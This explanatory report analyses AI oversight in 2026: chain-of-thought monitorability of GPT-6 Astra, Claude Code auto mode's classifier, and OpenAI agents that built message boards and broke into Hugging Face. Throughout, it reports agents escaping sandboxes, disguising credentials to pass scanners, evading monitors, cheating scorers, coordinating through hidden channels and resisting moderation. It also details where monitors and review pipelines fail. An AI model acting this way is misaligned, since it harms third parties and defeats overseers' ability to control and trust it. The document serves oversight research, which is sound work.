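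Most of the gap arose because Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing, before it acts. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length. It remained in a test of destructive actions and in one where a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning gave grounds that seemed independent of that opinion. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as normal restructuring of the code, while Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate.

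Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but part of that gain is not reassuring. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra's score was higher because it hid them less well.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. To measure this control, researchers ask a model to follow a rule in its reasoning, such as alternating upper-case and lower-case letters, while it solves a problem. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, and it then answered a trivia question correctly.

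That question needed no written reasoning, so the example fits Korbak and colleagues' distinction between reasoning a model has to write out and reasoning it only tends to write out. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning that a task requires, but Astra needs written reasoning for fewer tasks. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

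OpenAI hasn't established the cause. It is fairly confident that no significant grading of the reasoning was involved and that architectural changes do not explain the difference. Astra's control over its reasoning and its ability to work without reasoning both increased during RL. If OpenAI is right, the safeguard weakened even though the company had largely followed its own rule.

Pressure for short reasoning could cause this. Anwar and colleagues rewarded an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, for reaching correct answers with less text. Another model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was, from 0 to 4, and the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 in 200 training steps. Their repair recovered 56 per cent of that loss and kept 80 per cent of the reduction in length. This suggests that developers may be able to undo some of the damage while keeping most of the reduction in length, though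 it doesn't show how Astra's reasoning became shorter.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to carry out sabotage in copies of the company's systems and hide it from monitors. Astra evaded monitors that read only its reasoning much more often than Sol did. A specialized monitor with the full record, tuned to miss as little as possible, caught nearly all of the sabotage. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority that alerts the security team. Because Astra was told to hide, these tests measure its ability to evade monitors, not its inclination to do so. However, in one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor was present was enough to make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. OpenAI had earlier found that its models reasoned more about grading and oversight as some RL training progressed.

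OpenAI justified the release partly by evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. But the monitor judged both models from their chains of thought, so Astra may have received fewer flags partly because it wrote fewer incriminating things there. The test with the forbidden target is better evidence because it counted attacks. OpenAI has extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, including in training, and is studying monitors that read a model's internal activations. It has also promised not to accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned.

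### Several agents at once

There is little evidence from multi-agent training. In the experiments above, a monitor judges one agent's work at a time, and no second agent learns to respond to what the first one writes.

OpenAI tested Sol and Astra for unintended contact between agents. On tasks similar to those in the July 2026 incident, 43 per cent of a sample of Sol's rollouts contained speculation about other agents and whether they could be contacted, compared with under 4 per cent for Astra. This fall is hard to interpret, because Astra may have considered the possibility without writing it down. In another test, agents on a browsing task could find a simulated message board with instructions to misbehave. Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of samples and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. Astra engaged with it in 27 per cent and never followed the instructions. These figures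 are more reliable because they measure what the agents did.

Both tests used finished models, and OpenAI had written the messages on the board in advance. The company says the tests do not cover contact between agents working for the same user in the same software, which it had noticed in internal testing. Neither test shows what would happen if developers penalized agents for stating a joint plan in their reasoning while the agents were still learning together. The agents might drop the plan, or they might keep carrying it out through messages that look harmless to a monitor reading each rollout separately.

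## Human review of OpenAI's internal agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. These agents were doing ordinary work for the company and their parameters weren't changing, so the programme was not a safeguard on training. Like training monitors, though, it depended on a person to read the alerts and judge them correctly.

### From a transcript to a reviewer

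*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study by GovAI, an AI governance research centre, outlines how human review of internal agents works at OpenAI and Anthropic, apparently the only companies to have published anything about it. Reviewers see what a monitor has flagged only after the agent has acted, so they can limit further damage but can't prevent the first harmful step.

Most training workloads had no equivalent coverage at the time. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring of reasoning had concentrated on internal coding rather than research workloads, which include training runs and capability tests. By August 2026 the company required monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models use.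 The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and the staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

OpenAI's main published evidence that the monitor works is that it flagged every transcript employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose 60 sessions go wrong, 20 of them obviously, and employees report ten of the obvious ones. A monitor that catches all 20 obvious cases and none of the subtle ones will flag every session the employees reported, but only a third of the 60 that went wrong.

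Anthropic tests its monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. It reports how often the monitor flags them, but not how many get past the later filters and reach a person. The share of bad sessions that end in a response is a product of several rates:

*share of sessions monitored × share of bad ones flagged × share of flags that reach a person × share that the person escalates*

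Hypothetical rates of 90, 95, 80 and 75 per cent for the four steps multiply to about 51 per cent, although no single rate looks bad. GovAI recommends that companies publish each of these rates, along with the delay between an attack and its detection. It adds that the last three steps are worth measuring only with realistic synthetic attacks.

OpenAI also offers a version of the monitor to customers who build products on its models. According to its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, a flag means that someone should review the agent's actions, but does not establish that the agent disobeyed. Whether the system can stop a conversation depends on how the customer's software connects to the model. Some connections allow automatic stopping, some produce only alerts, and one older type has no coverage. Even when an alert records that OpenAI registered a block, customers have to check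 their own records to confirm that the agent stopped and to find any action it finished before the monitor reacted.

### The long-horizon model

OpenAI's most detailed account of pausing internal use of a model concerns the long-task model mentioned earlier, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. OpenAI had given a limited number of staff access to the model, and on 20 July 2026 it disclosed what had gone wrong.

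In one case, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a real improvement. The model had been told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit work publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, after spending an hour finding a way around the sandbox that was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

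OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. Neither pausing nor returning to an earlier checkpoint could have withdrawn the information.

In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions that it wasn't supposed to see, and tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential to get past the scanner. It described what it was doing in its reasoning and in comments to the user. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking single actions was no longer enough for tasks of this length. The model's openness helped here, but reviewers can't rely on it because GPT-6 Astra writes much less before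 it acts.

OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had observed.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long rollouts, having found that its models tended to lose track of them.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole rollout as it develops and can pause the session. The user then examines the work and may let it continue if the alarm was false.
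- It made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and staff judged all the missed actions to be low severity. The model did not always attempt the same thing on replay, so part of the difference could be chance. OpenAI did not publish the percentage of actions caught before or after the change.

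People could also disagree about whether the missed cases were low severity. The model started a second coding session with a setting that removes approval checks, which it didn't need. It explored its user's other machines and tried but failed to enter other employees' machines. It also issued a command to terminate every process on its machine that it had permission to terminate, and the command failed only because it timed out.

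OpenAI then restored limited access. After several weeks it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the monitor cautious at first and was adjusting it to interrupt less often. OpenAI published this account the same day it concluded that its agents had probably been involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents in that case were running in capability tests without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, so the good results on one monitored model were little evidence about workloads elsewhere in the company.

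Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised OpenAI for the pause and for disclosing it, but objected that the safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts and do not remove its tendency to make them. He doubts that forgotten instructions were the main problem, since the model seemed to prioritise finishing the task over instructions still in its context. The credential case supports him, because the model deliberately evaded a control. OpenAI reports that better results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, which suggests that the model itself changed somewhat, but without figures outsiders cannot tell how much. Mowshowitz also asks why the earlier system caught the problems only afterwards. A monitor that can pause a session partly addresses this concern, if it reacts before the harmful step.

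Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as roon, who wrote that the company had taken down "a well loved system" and that this set back its own progress to some extent. Facebook lost nothing by restarting its negotiating bots, so OpenAI's pause is better evidence that a company will stop using something valuable. However, OpenAI only stopped a limited group from using one model, which is a much smaller sacrifice than halting a major training run.

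### How much review a monitor creates

Monitors that interrupt or alert people take up their time. In an invented example, a monitor with 95 per cent recall and a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate checks 1,000,000 rollouts, of which 100 are bad. It catches 95 of the bad rollouts and also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alerts are genuine. If a person spends ten minutes on each of the 1,095 alerts, the review takes about 183 hours, or more than four and a half working weeks.

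A second automated check can filter the alerts before a person sees them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for such a design. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the riskier actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in place of the user. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second stage reasons carefully, but only about actions that the first stage has flagged. The first stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4 per cent but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17 per cent.

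The second stage therefore kept about 5 per cent of the false alarms and 89 per cent of the true alarms. The middle row of the table applies those proportions to the invented example. The last row shows the opposite arrangement, in which a person sees a rollout if either of two monitors flags it. This calculation assumes that the second monitor has 83 per cent recall and a 0.4 per cent false-positive rate, and that the two monitors err independently.

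| Arrangement | Bad rollouts that reach a person | False alerts | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 95 of 100 | about 1,000 | 183 hours |
| Second check filters the alerts | 84 of 100 | about 47 | 22 hours |
| Either monitor can raise an alert | 99 of 100 | about 5,000 | 849 hours |

Filtering saves 161 hours and loses 11 more bad rollouts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the 11 contain, and they are unlikely to be a random sample. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A filter with this weakness would keep discarding the same kind of case, so reviewers would never learn about it.

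The two stages also share blind spots because they read the same material. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results of the agent's actions, because they may contain planted instructions. The classifier therefore can't determine whether an agent that cancels a job looked up the job's name or made it up. A monitor that reads the chain of thought could sometimes detect this, so combining the two kinds of monitor catches more than running either kind twice.

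Anthropic's 17 per cent comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic's rates are also for single actions, whereas the table counts whole rollouts. If each action has a 0.4 per cent chance of a false alarm, a rollout with 100 actions has about a 33 per cent chance of at least one. Claude Code handles false alarms by sending the agent a refusal and letting it try something safer. The agent stops and calls for a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

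### How closely people look

Before auto mode, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each command that might do harm. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and later reported 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most commands are safe and a careful user would approve them too, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Users do sometimes push back, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks, although they may do so because they dislike the approach rather than because they have spotted a danger.

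An experiment in the same report tested attention directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. The software replaced the text of a single request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after answering 50 or more requests.

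The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. These results give little support for using both safeguards in the hope that people will catch what the classifier misses.

The testers were working on other people's code and had nothing of their own at risk, so an engineer protecting her own database would probably do better. Anthropic was also testing its own product, in a study that supported making it the default. But its data from real use showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may work on riskier systems.

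A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed the checks or turned off approval requests for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. According to The Decoder's report on an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users allow it more freedom.

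Anthropic's staff run auto mode by default, and one of its interventions protected training jobs. During a long session, an agent tried to terminate processes across about 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. An employee tired from reviewing many requests might well have approved them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

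These figures don't apply directly to the people who review alerts at OpenAI. A reviewer with ten minutes and a full transcript is more likely to catch a real problem than a programmer who wants to get back to work, and one in eleven alerts is genuine, which is often enough to keep a reviewer attentive. The long-horizon model's monitor is closer to the Claude Code experiment because it leaves the decision to the user, who wants the task finished and may have dismissed several false alarms that day. OpenAI could test how well users make this decision by inserting synthetic attacks and counting how many they stop.

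Reviewers also have to decide how to respond to what they notice. In June 2026, responders at OpenAI correctly traced an alert to agents in a running evaluation, but OpenAI's on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

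## OpenAI's message board, May to July 2026: what was noticed and who decided

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym evaluation continue. It tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Two weeks later, agents taking the test broke into Hugging Face. They coordinated through a message board that agents had set up on one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI staff had seen agents using such a board at least twice before the break-in.

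During RL, the agents formed the habit of leaving messages, but the break-in happened during evaluations. The parameters stay fixed in evaluations, so agents can learn from one another only by reading what others have written.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes five points at which its staff learned that something was wrong.

| Date in 2026 | Who had the warning | What they knew | What they did |
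|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team that OpenAI does not name | An agent was using a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Agents in ExploitGym were using a server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network | Advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders and their leaders | Agents had taken control of the server, but the leaders did not know about the message board | Rebuilt the server; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
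| 16–17 July | OpenAI, from Hugging Face's public announcement | Someone had attacked Hugging Face | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Security responders | Unusual use of credentials, which they traced to ExploitGym | Began stopping the evaluation, and fully blocked it by 20 July |

### Notes between training tasks

The server ran Artifactory, a commercial program that stores software packages. Agents could install packages from it without connecting to the internet themselves. OpenAI gave agents in many separate sandboxes the same login, which let them write files to the server as well as fetch files from it.

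On 8 May an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible, but the agent had no internet access. After a long effort, the agent tried to reach the documents through Artifactory. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. On 12 May an agent in another run was missing a file of protein data. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this one and began adding their own, which the shared login already allowed.

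OpenAI was now unintentionally running multi-agent training, because one agent's notes had become part of another's experience. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using information from the board. That same day, agents in an unrelated research job, which did have some internet access, found login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and used them to create content on Hugging Face's site. This happened more than six weeks before the July break-in, and OpenAI has no evidence that it led to the break-in.

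Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said whether the team could stop a run, whom it told, or whether it understood that several runs were affected. Nothing in the company's account suggests that the team blocked the access or that anyone removed the notes.

This was probably the best opportunity to prevent what followed. The board was two weeks old, and removing the agents' write access to the server might have closed it. Engineers could also have checked which rollouts had used the notes before using those rollouts for further updates. Instead, OpenAI began training another model on 11 June with access to the same server and its messages, according to Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on the company's talk at the Black Hat security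 conference. Willison wondered whether OpenAI meant training runs or evaluations, but OpenAI's later report confirms that the agents that left the May notes were in training.

In the talk, OpenAI called the June model "highly persistent". This matches OpenAI's description of Internal Model 1 (IM1), the research model that later did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI confirms that IM1 trained while the message board and the unintended internet access existed.

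### The June alert

On 26 June, agents in ExploitGym took administrator control of the server, and an agent running on IM1 created a lasting account there. The next day, a security tool raised an alert because something inside the research network was scanning other machines for open connections, as intruders often do. The on-call responders correctly traced the scanning to ExploitGym and recognized the message board, but they apparently missed the takeover, which OpenAI reports finding only on 5 July.

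OpenAI does not explain why they advised against stopping. One likely reason is that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to hack, so an alert about hacking can look like a sign that the test is working. The message board was better evidence of a problem, because agents on separate tasks were not supposed to be in contact. Responders could see its importance only if they knew the evaluation's rules as well as how the network was supposed to behave.

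It is also unclear how much power the responders had. OpenAI writes that they "advised", which suggests that someone else could have made the decision, but it doesn't say whom they advised. If the test had been stopped, OpenAI would have lost only some test results, and it could have run the test again later. Instead, the agents kept control of the server for another week.

### The outage and the restart

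Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server, which stopped working. The outage got more attention than either of the earlier warnings. Responders investigated on 5 July and found an unauthorized account and programs that the agents had installed. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day they removed the shared login from new research jobs and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. They also reported a previously unknown flaw to the maker of Artifactory.

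This was a competent response to a break-in on a server. The leaders in charge had the authority to take an important service offline, and presumably could also have kept the evaluations closed, but they lacked the information that would have given them a reason to. According to OpenAI, they were not aware that the message board existed or that the agents' communication was important. The late-May team and the June responders had both known about the board, and the responders' copy of the storage may well have contained the messages.

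Rebuilding the server erased the board but did not change the models. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents again reached the internet through it. By that afternoon they had a new message board, with messages written as directory names. Removing the shared login had not prevented this because the new board did not need it.

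OpenAI points out that the agents that built the second board ran on a model that had trained while the first one existed. The board returned quickly, which fits the idea that they had learned the habit in RL. But the agent of 12 May left its note without finding any earlier board, so a stuck agent with somewhere to write may leave notes without having learned to in training. OpenAI could test which explanation is right by giving the same tasks to a similar model trained in properly isolated sandboxes, but it has published no such comparison. Either way, the restart put persistent agents back on the same hard tasks with a shared server they could write to.

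### The break-in and the stop

On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect to the internet, and the agent then got out through the package server. OpenAI reports no alert from the blocked attempt. The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown weaknesses to run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copy private data and code. Most of these agents ran on IM1, and the others on GPT-5.6 Sol.

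Agents also made decisions for one another. OpenAI quotes the reasoning of an agent that was preparing to run commands on Hugging Face's systems. The agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent, which had no more authority than the first, then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and continued.

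Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask about OpenAI's own data, but did not yet know that its agents were involved. It discovered this after an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July about a separate attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Some of these agents ran on another internal model, from the same family as Astra, and used material that earlier agents had left on the package server. The July rebuild had cleared the old messages, but new ones had accumulated within two weeks.

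Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and taken control of one of the machines that ran the server. If OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for severe alerts had applied and the alert had reached staff immediately, they would have had to pause the runs at around 12:35, about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

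On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. That is how OpenAI discovered its role, nine days after the break-in began. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI on its own, since its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. Blocking ExploitGym stopped the test, but OpenAI did not stop all training and use of IM1 until 25 July.

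### What led agents to share notes and break in

In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It lists impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. These conditions reinforced each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for help. In May two of them lacked files or access that their tasks required. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. (Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible.)

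Hard tasks also kept agents working for longer. OpenAI had trained IM1 to be persistent, and in ExploitGym OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. Agents that used more reasoning were more likely to find the board and take part. OpenAI does not separate the effect of a task's difficulty from the effect of the extra time, and difficulty probably had its effect partly by making agents work longer.

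Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, some of them days earlier. They kept going because they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scoring program would also check whether they had exploited the intended weakness. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. Impossible tasks do not explain why these agents continued. OpenAI now trains models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, but that may help less with an agent that believes it has the answer and only needs to satisfy the scorer.

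During training, agents had often benefited from going beyond the intended method. In one example from OpenAI, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site that offered no way to set the time. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time there, and received a positive reward. The scoring program checked only the result, as it did when another agent copied the software it was supposed to recreate. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing increased during a training run that contributed to IM1.

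IM1 had also trained to work with other agents, and OpenAI traces its models' use of side channels to that experience. The package server gave the agents a shared place to write, which let them cooperate. Without it, a persistent agent could still have cheated, but it would have had to find every weakness itself. The notes also outlasted the agents that wrote them, so an agent in June could use what another had discovered in May.

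Finally, the evaluations lacked several safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. When the company later tested agents on ExploitGym with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI's experiments of this kind, which it calls preliminary, suggest that instructions can suppress the behaviour, but they do not show that the tendency is gone from the model's parameters. A company that wants to measure a model's full hacking ability also has a reason to leave such instructions out.

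Even if each rollout was very unlikely to start a board, one could still start because there were so many rollouts. If one in 100,000 rollouts leaves a note on a shared server, a million rollouts will leave about ten notes, and any later agent that lists the server's files may find them.

### A message board on a German wiki

OpenAI's agents had also been leaving messages for each other in public. On 4 September 2026, four researchers, led by a group called the Nightingale Collective, published evidence that agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), and the agents made more than 15,000. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that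 they exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, summarizes the researchers' timeline:

- 11 May: agents try out edits on a related wiki.
- 24 May: agents begin posting on DseWiki.
- 2 June: a human moderator notices the posts and removes them as spam.
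- 16 June: activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the following week.
- 19 June: agents notice that the moderator is deleting pages and start making backup copies.
- 22 June: activity stops.
- 1–2 July: agents make a last burst of edits on a different subject.

tbreak (2026), also drawing on the researchers' report, describes 11 May as the first attempt to edit the group of wikis and 24 May as the first success. The main activity therefore lasted about a month, in the same weeks as the first board on OpenAI's server. Those dates do not cover everything the agents did. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that the researchers had found activity on 12 more websites, some of it from before the original period and some from after it.

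It is unclear whether these agents were in training. Willison assumes they were, and suggests that RL could have taught later agents which wiki to use, but he asks OpenAI to confirm this. Nolan describes their work as evaluation tasks. The posts fit both accounts, because developers use similar web-research questions for training and testing. OpenAI's 5 September statement refers to misalignment in "training, evaluation, and deployment" without placing the wiki in any of these. If the agents were in training, any posts that helped them score well could have changed the model's parameters and spread the habit of using the wiki, whereas in an evaluation the habit would have had to come from somewhere else.

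The wiki incident weakens OpenAI's claim that the July incident needed a rare combination of events. The agents on the wiki had permission to use the web, although the researchers doubt that they were supposed to write on it. Their search tasks were ordinary and harmless, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026). Their messages suggest that they were short of time rather than stuck on something impossible, and that they left answers to help others finish sooner. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026) reports that the researchers also think the underlying model was not the one that attacked Hugging Face. Two groups of agents, probably running on different models, each had a demanding task and a shared place to write, and they began using improvised message boards within two weeks of each other.

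The moderator is the first person known to have acted against one of the boards. A moderator could only delete pages, since only OpenAI could stop the agents, and the agents responded by copying the pages. OpenAI's engineers had the same problem in July, when they erased the messages on their own server and the agents built another board.

### What OpenAI knew about the wiki

Nolan reports that the edits stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI. The researchers conclude that employees had probably discovered the activity and shut the agents down. If so, someone at the company knew by about 22 June that its agents were secretly sharing advice. That was five days before the on-call responders advised against stopping ExploitGym and two weeks before the evaluations restarted. Mowshowitz accepts this reading and criticizes OpenAI for making those decisions without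 disclosing what it knew.

The evidence is circumstantial. A visit from a company address doesn't show who looked at the site or what that person understood, and the agents' tasks may have ended on their own. The edits of 1–2 July show that any shutdown in June was incomplete. *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a later date from Reuters' sources, who said officials learned of the case only "weeks ago". That points to the summer, after the Hugging Face breach. Both accounts could be true if a research team noticed the wiki in June and did not tell senior staff. The company handled its late-May observation of the other board in much the same way. OpenAI has not said what it knew or when.

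Reuters also reported that some employees wanted a wider investigation and met resistance, including from legal advisers. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* quotes OpenAI's denial that its legal team discouraged an investigation. That denial does not address resistance from other parts of the company.

### Why the warnings did not lead to a stop

OpenAI argues in its technical report that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit existing categories of safety or security incident. This describes the July response fairly well. The security team saw a compromised server and repaired it, while explaining why separate agents were cooperating was a job for people who study model behaviour. In September, the company explained that it had regarded the wiki as an example of misalignment similar to ones it had already published. That classification made the episode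 a research finding, which OpenAI did not have to announce as an incident.

The argument does not excuse how OpenAI responded to the earliest warning. OpenAI had denied many of these agents internet access, and staff did not need a new category to see that agents were breaking an explicit rule. OpenAI's accounts differ on how much it got wrong. Its technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but the summary published the same day says "should" instead of "could".

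OpenAI also points out that its reasoning monitors covered many of its most advanced RL runs but not these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for. An alert would also not have been enough by itself. Responders had one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and correctly identified its source. A rule requiring a pause unless staff could show that an alert was false would probably have made more difference that day than a better monitor.

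Outsiders have had little chance to check this account of who knew what. METR and Redwood Research were the two organisations that OpenAI invited to study the agents' behaviour, and they concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's investigation process. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted by Nolan, argued that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. No outside investigator has published interviews with the team that saw the board in May, the responders who gave the advice in June, or whoever approved the restart on 7 July.

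## What the records showed afterwards: the reviews by METR, Redwood and OpenAI

OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in on 26 August 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the same day. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. Both accounts rely on rollouts that people and models read afterwards. The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face and whether they managed to falsify their own records.

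### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July. The initial data were incomplete, so they ended up working there for six days over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run IM1, the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

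The agreement set seven questions about what the agents did and why. It formally covered 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the rollouts dated from 7 July or later. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so readers cannot use the outside report to confirm what OpenAI says about either.

The first data were very incomplete. OpenAI had picked about 285 rollouts by searching for signs of the break-in. To check their coverage, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those among the 285 rollouts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the rollouts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym rollout from that week that mentioned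 the main board, which brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action that produced 93 and a likely author for six more. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board, though with a sample of that size the true figure could plausibly be between 86 and 97 per cent.

Most of these rollouts were many millions of tokens long. Even at three million each, 1,300 rollouts would total about 4 billion tokens, and reading them would take one person roughly a century of work at the speed assumed earlier for the Diplomacy logs. The investigators therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They ran 12 searches over the full set, each for one type of behaviour, and checked selected passages by hand.

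Sol made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of rollouts. It also tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of Sol reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, since other agents on the board had approved the change. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed any.

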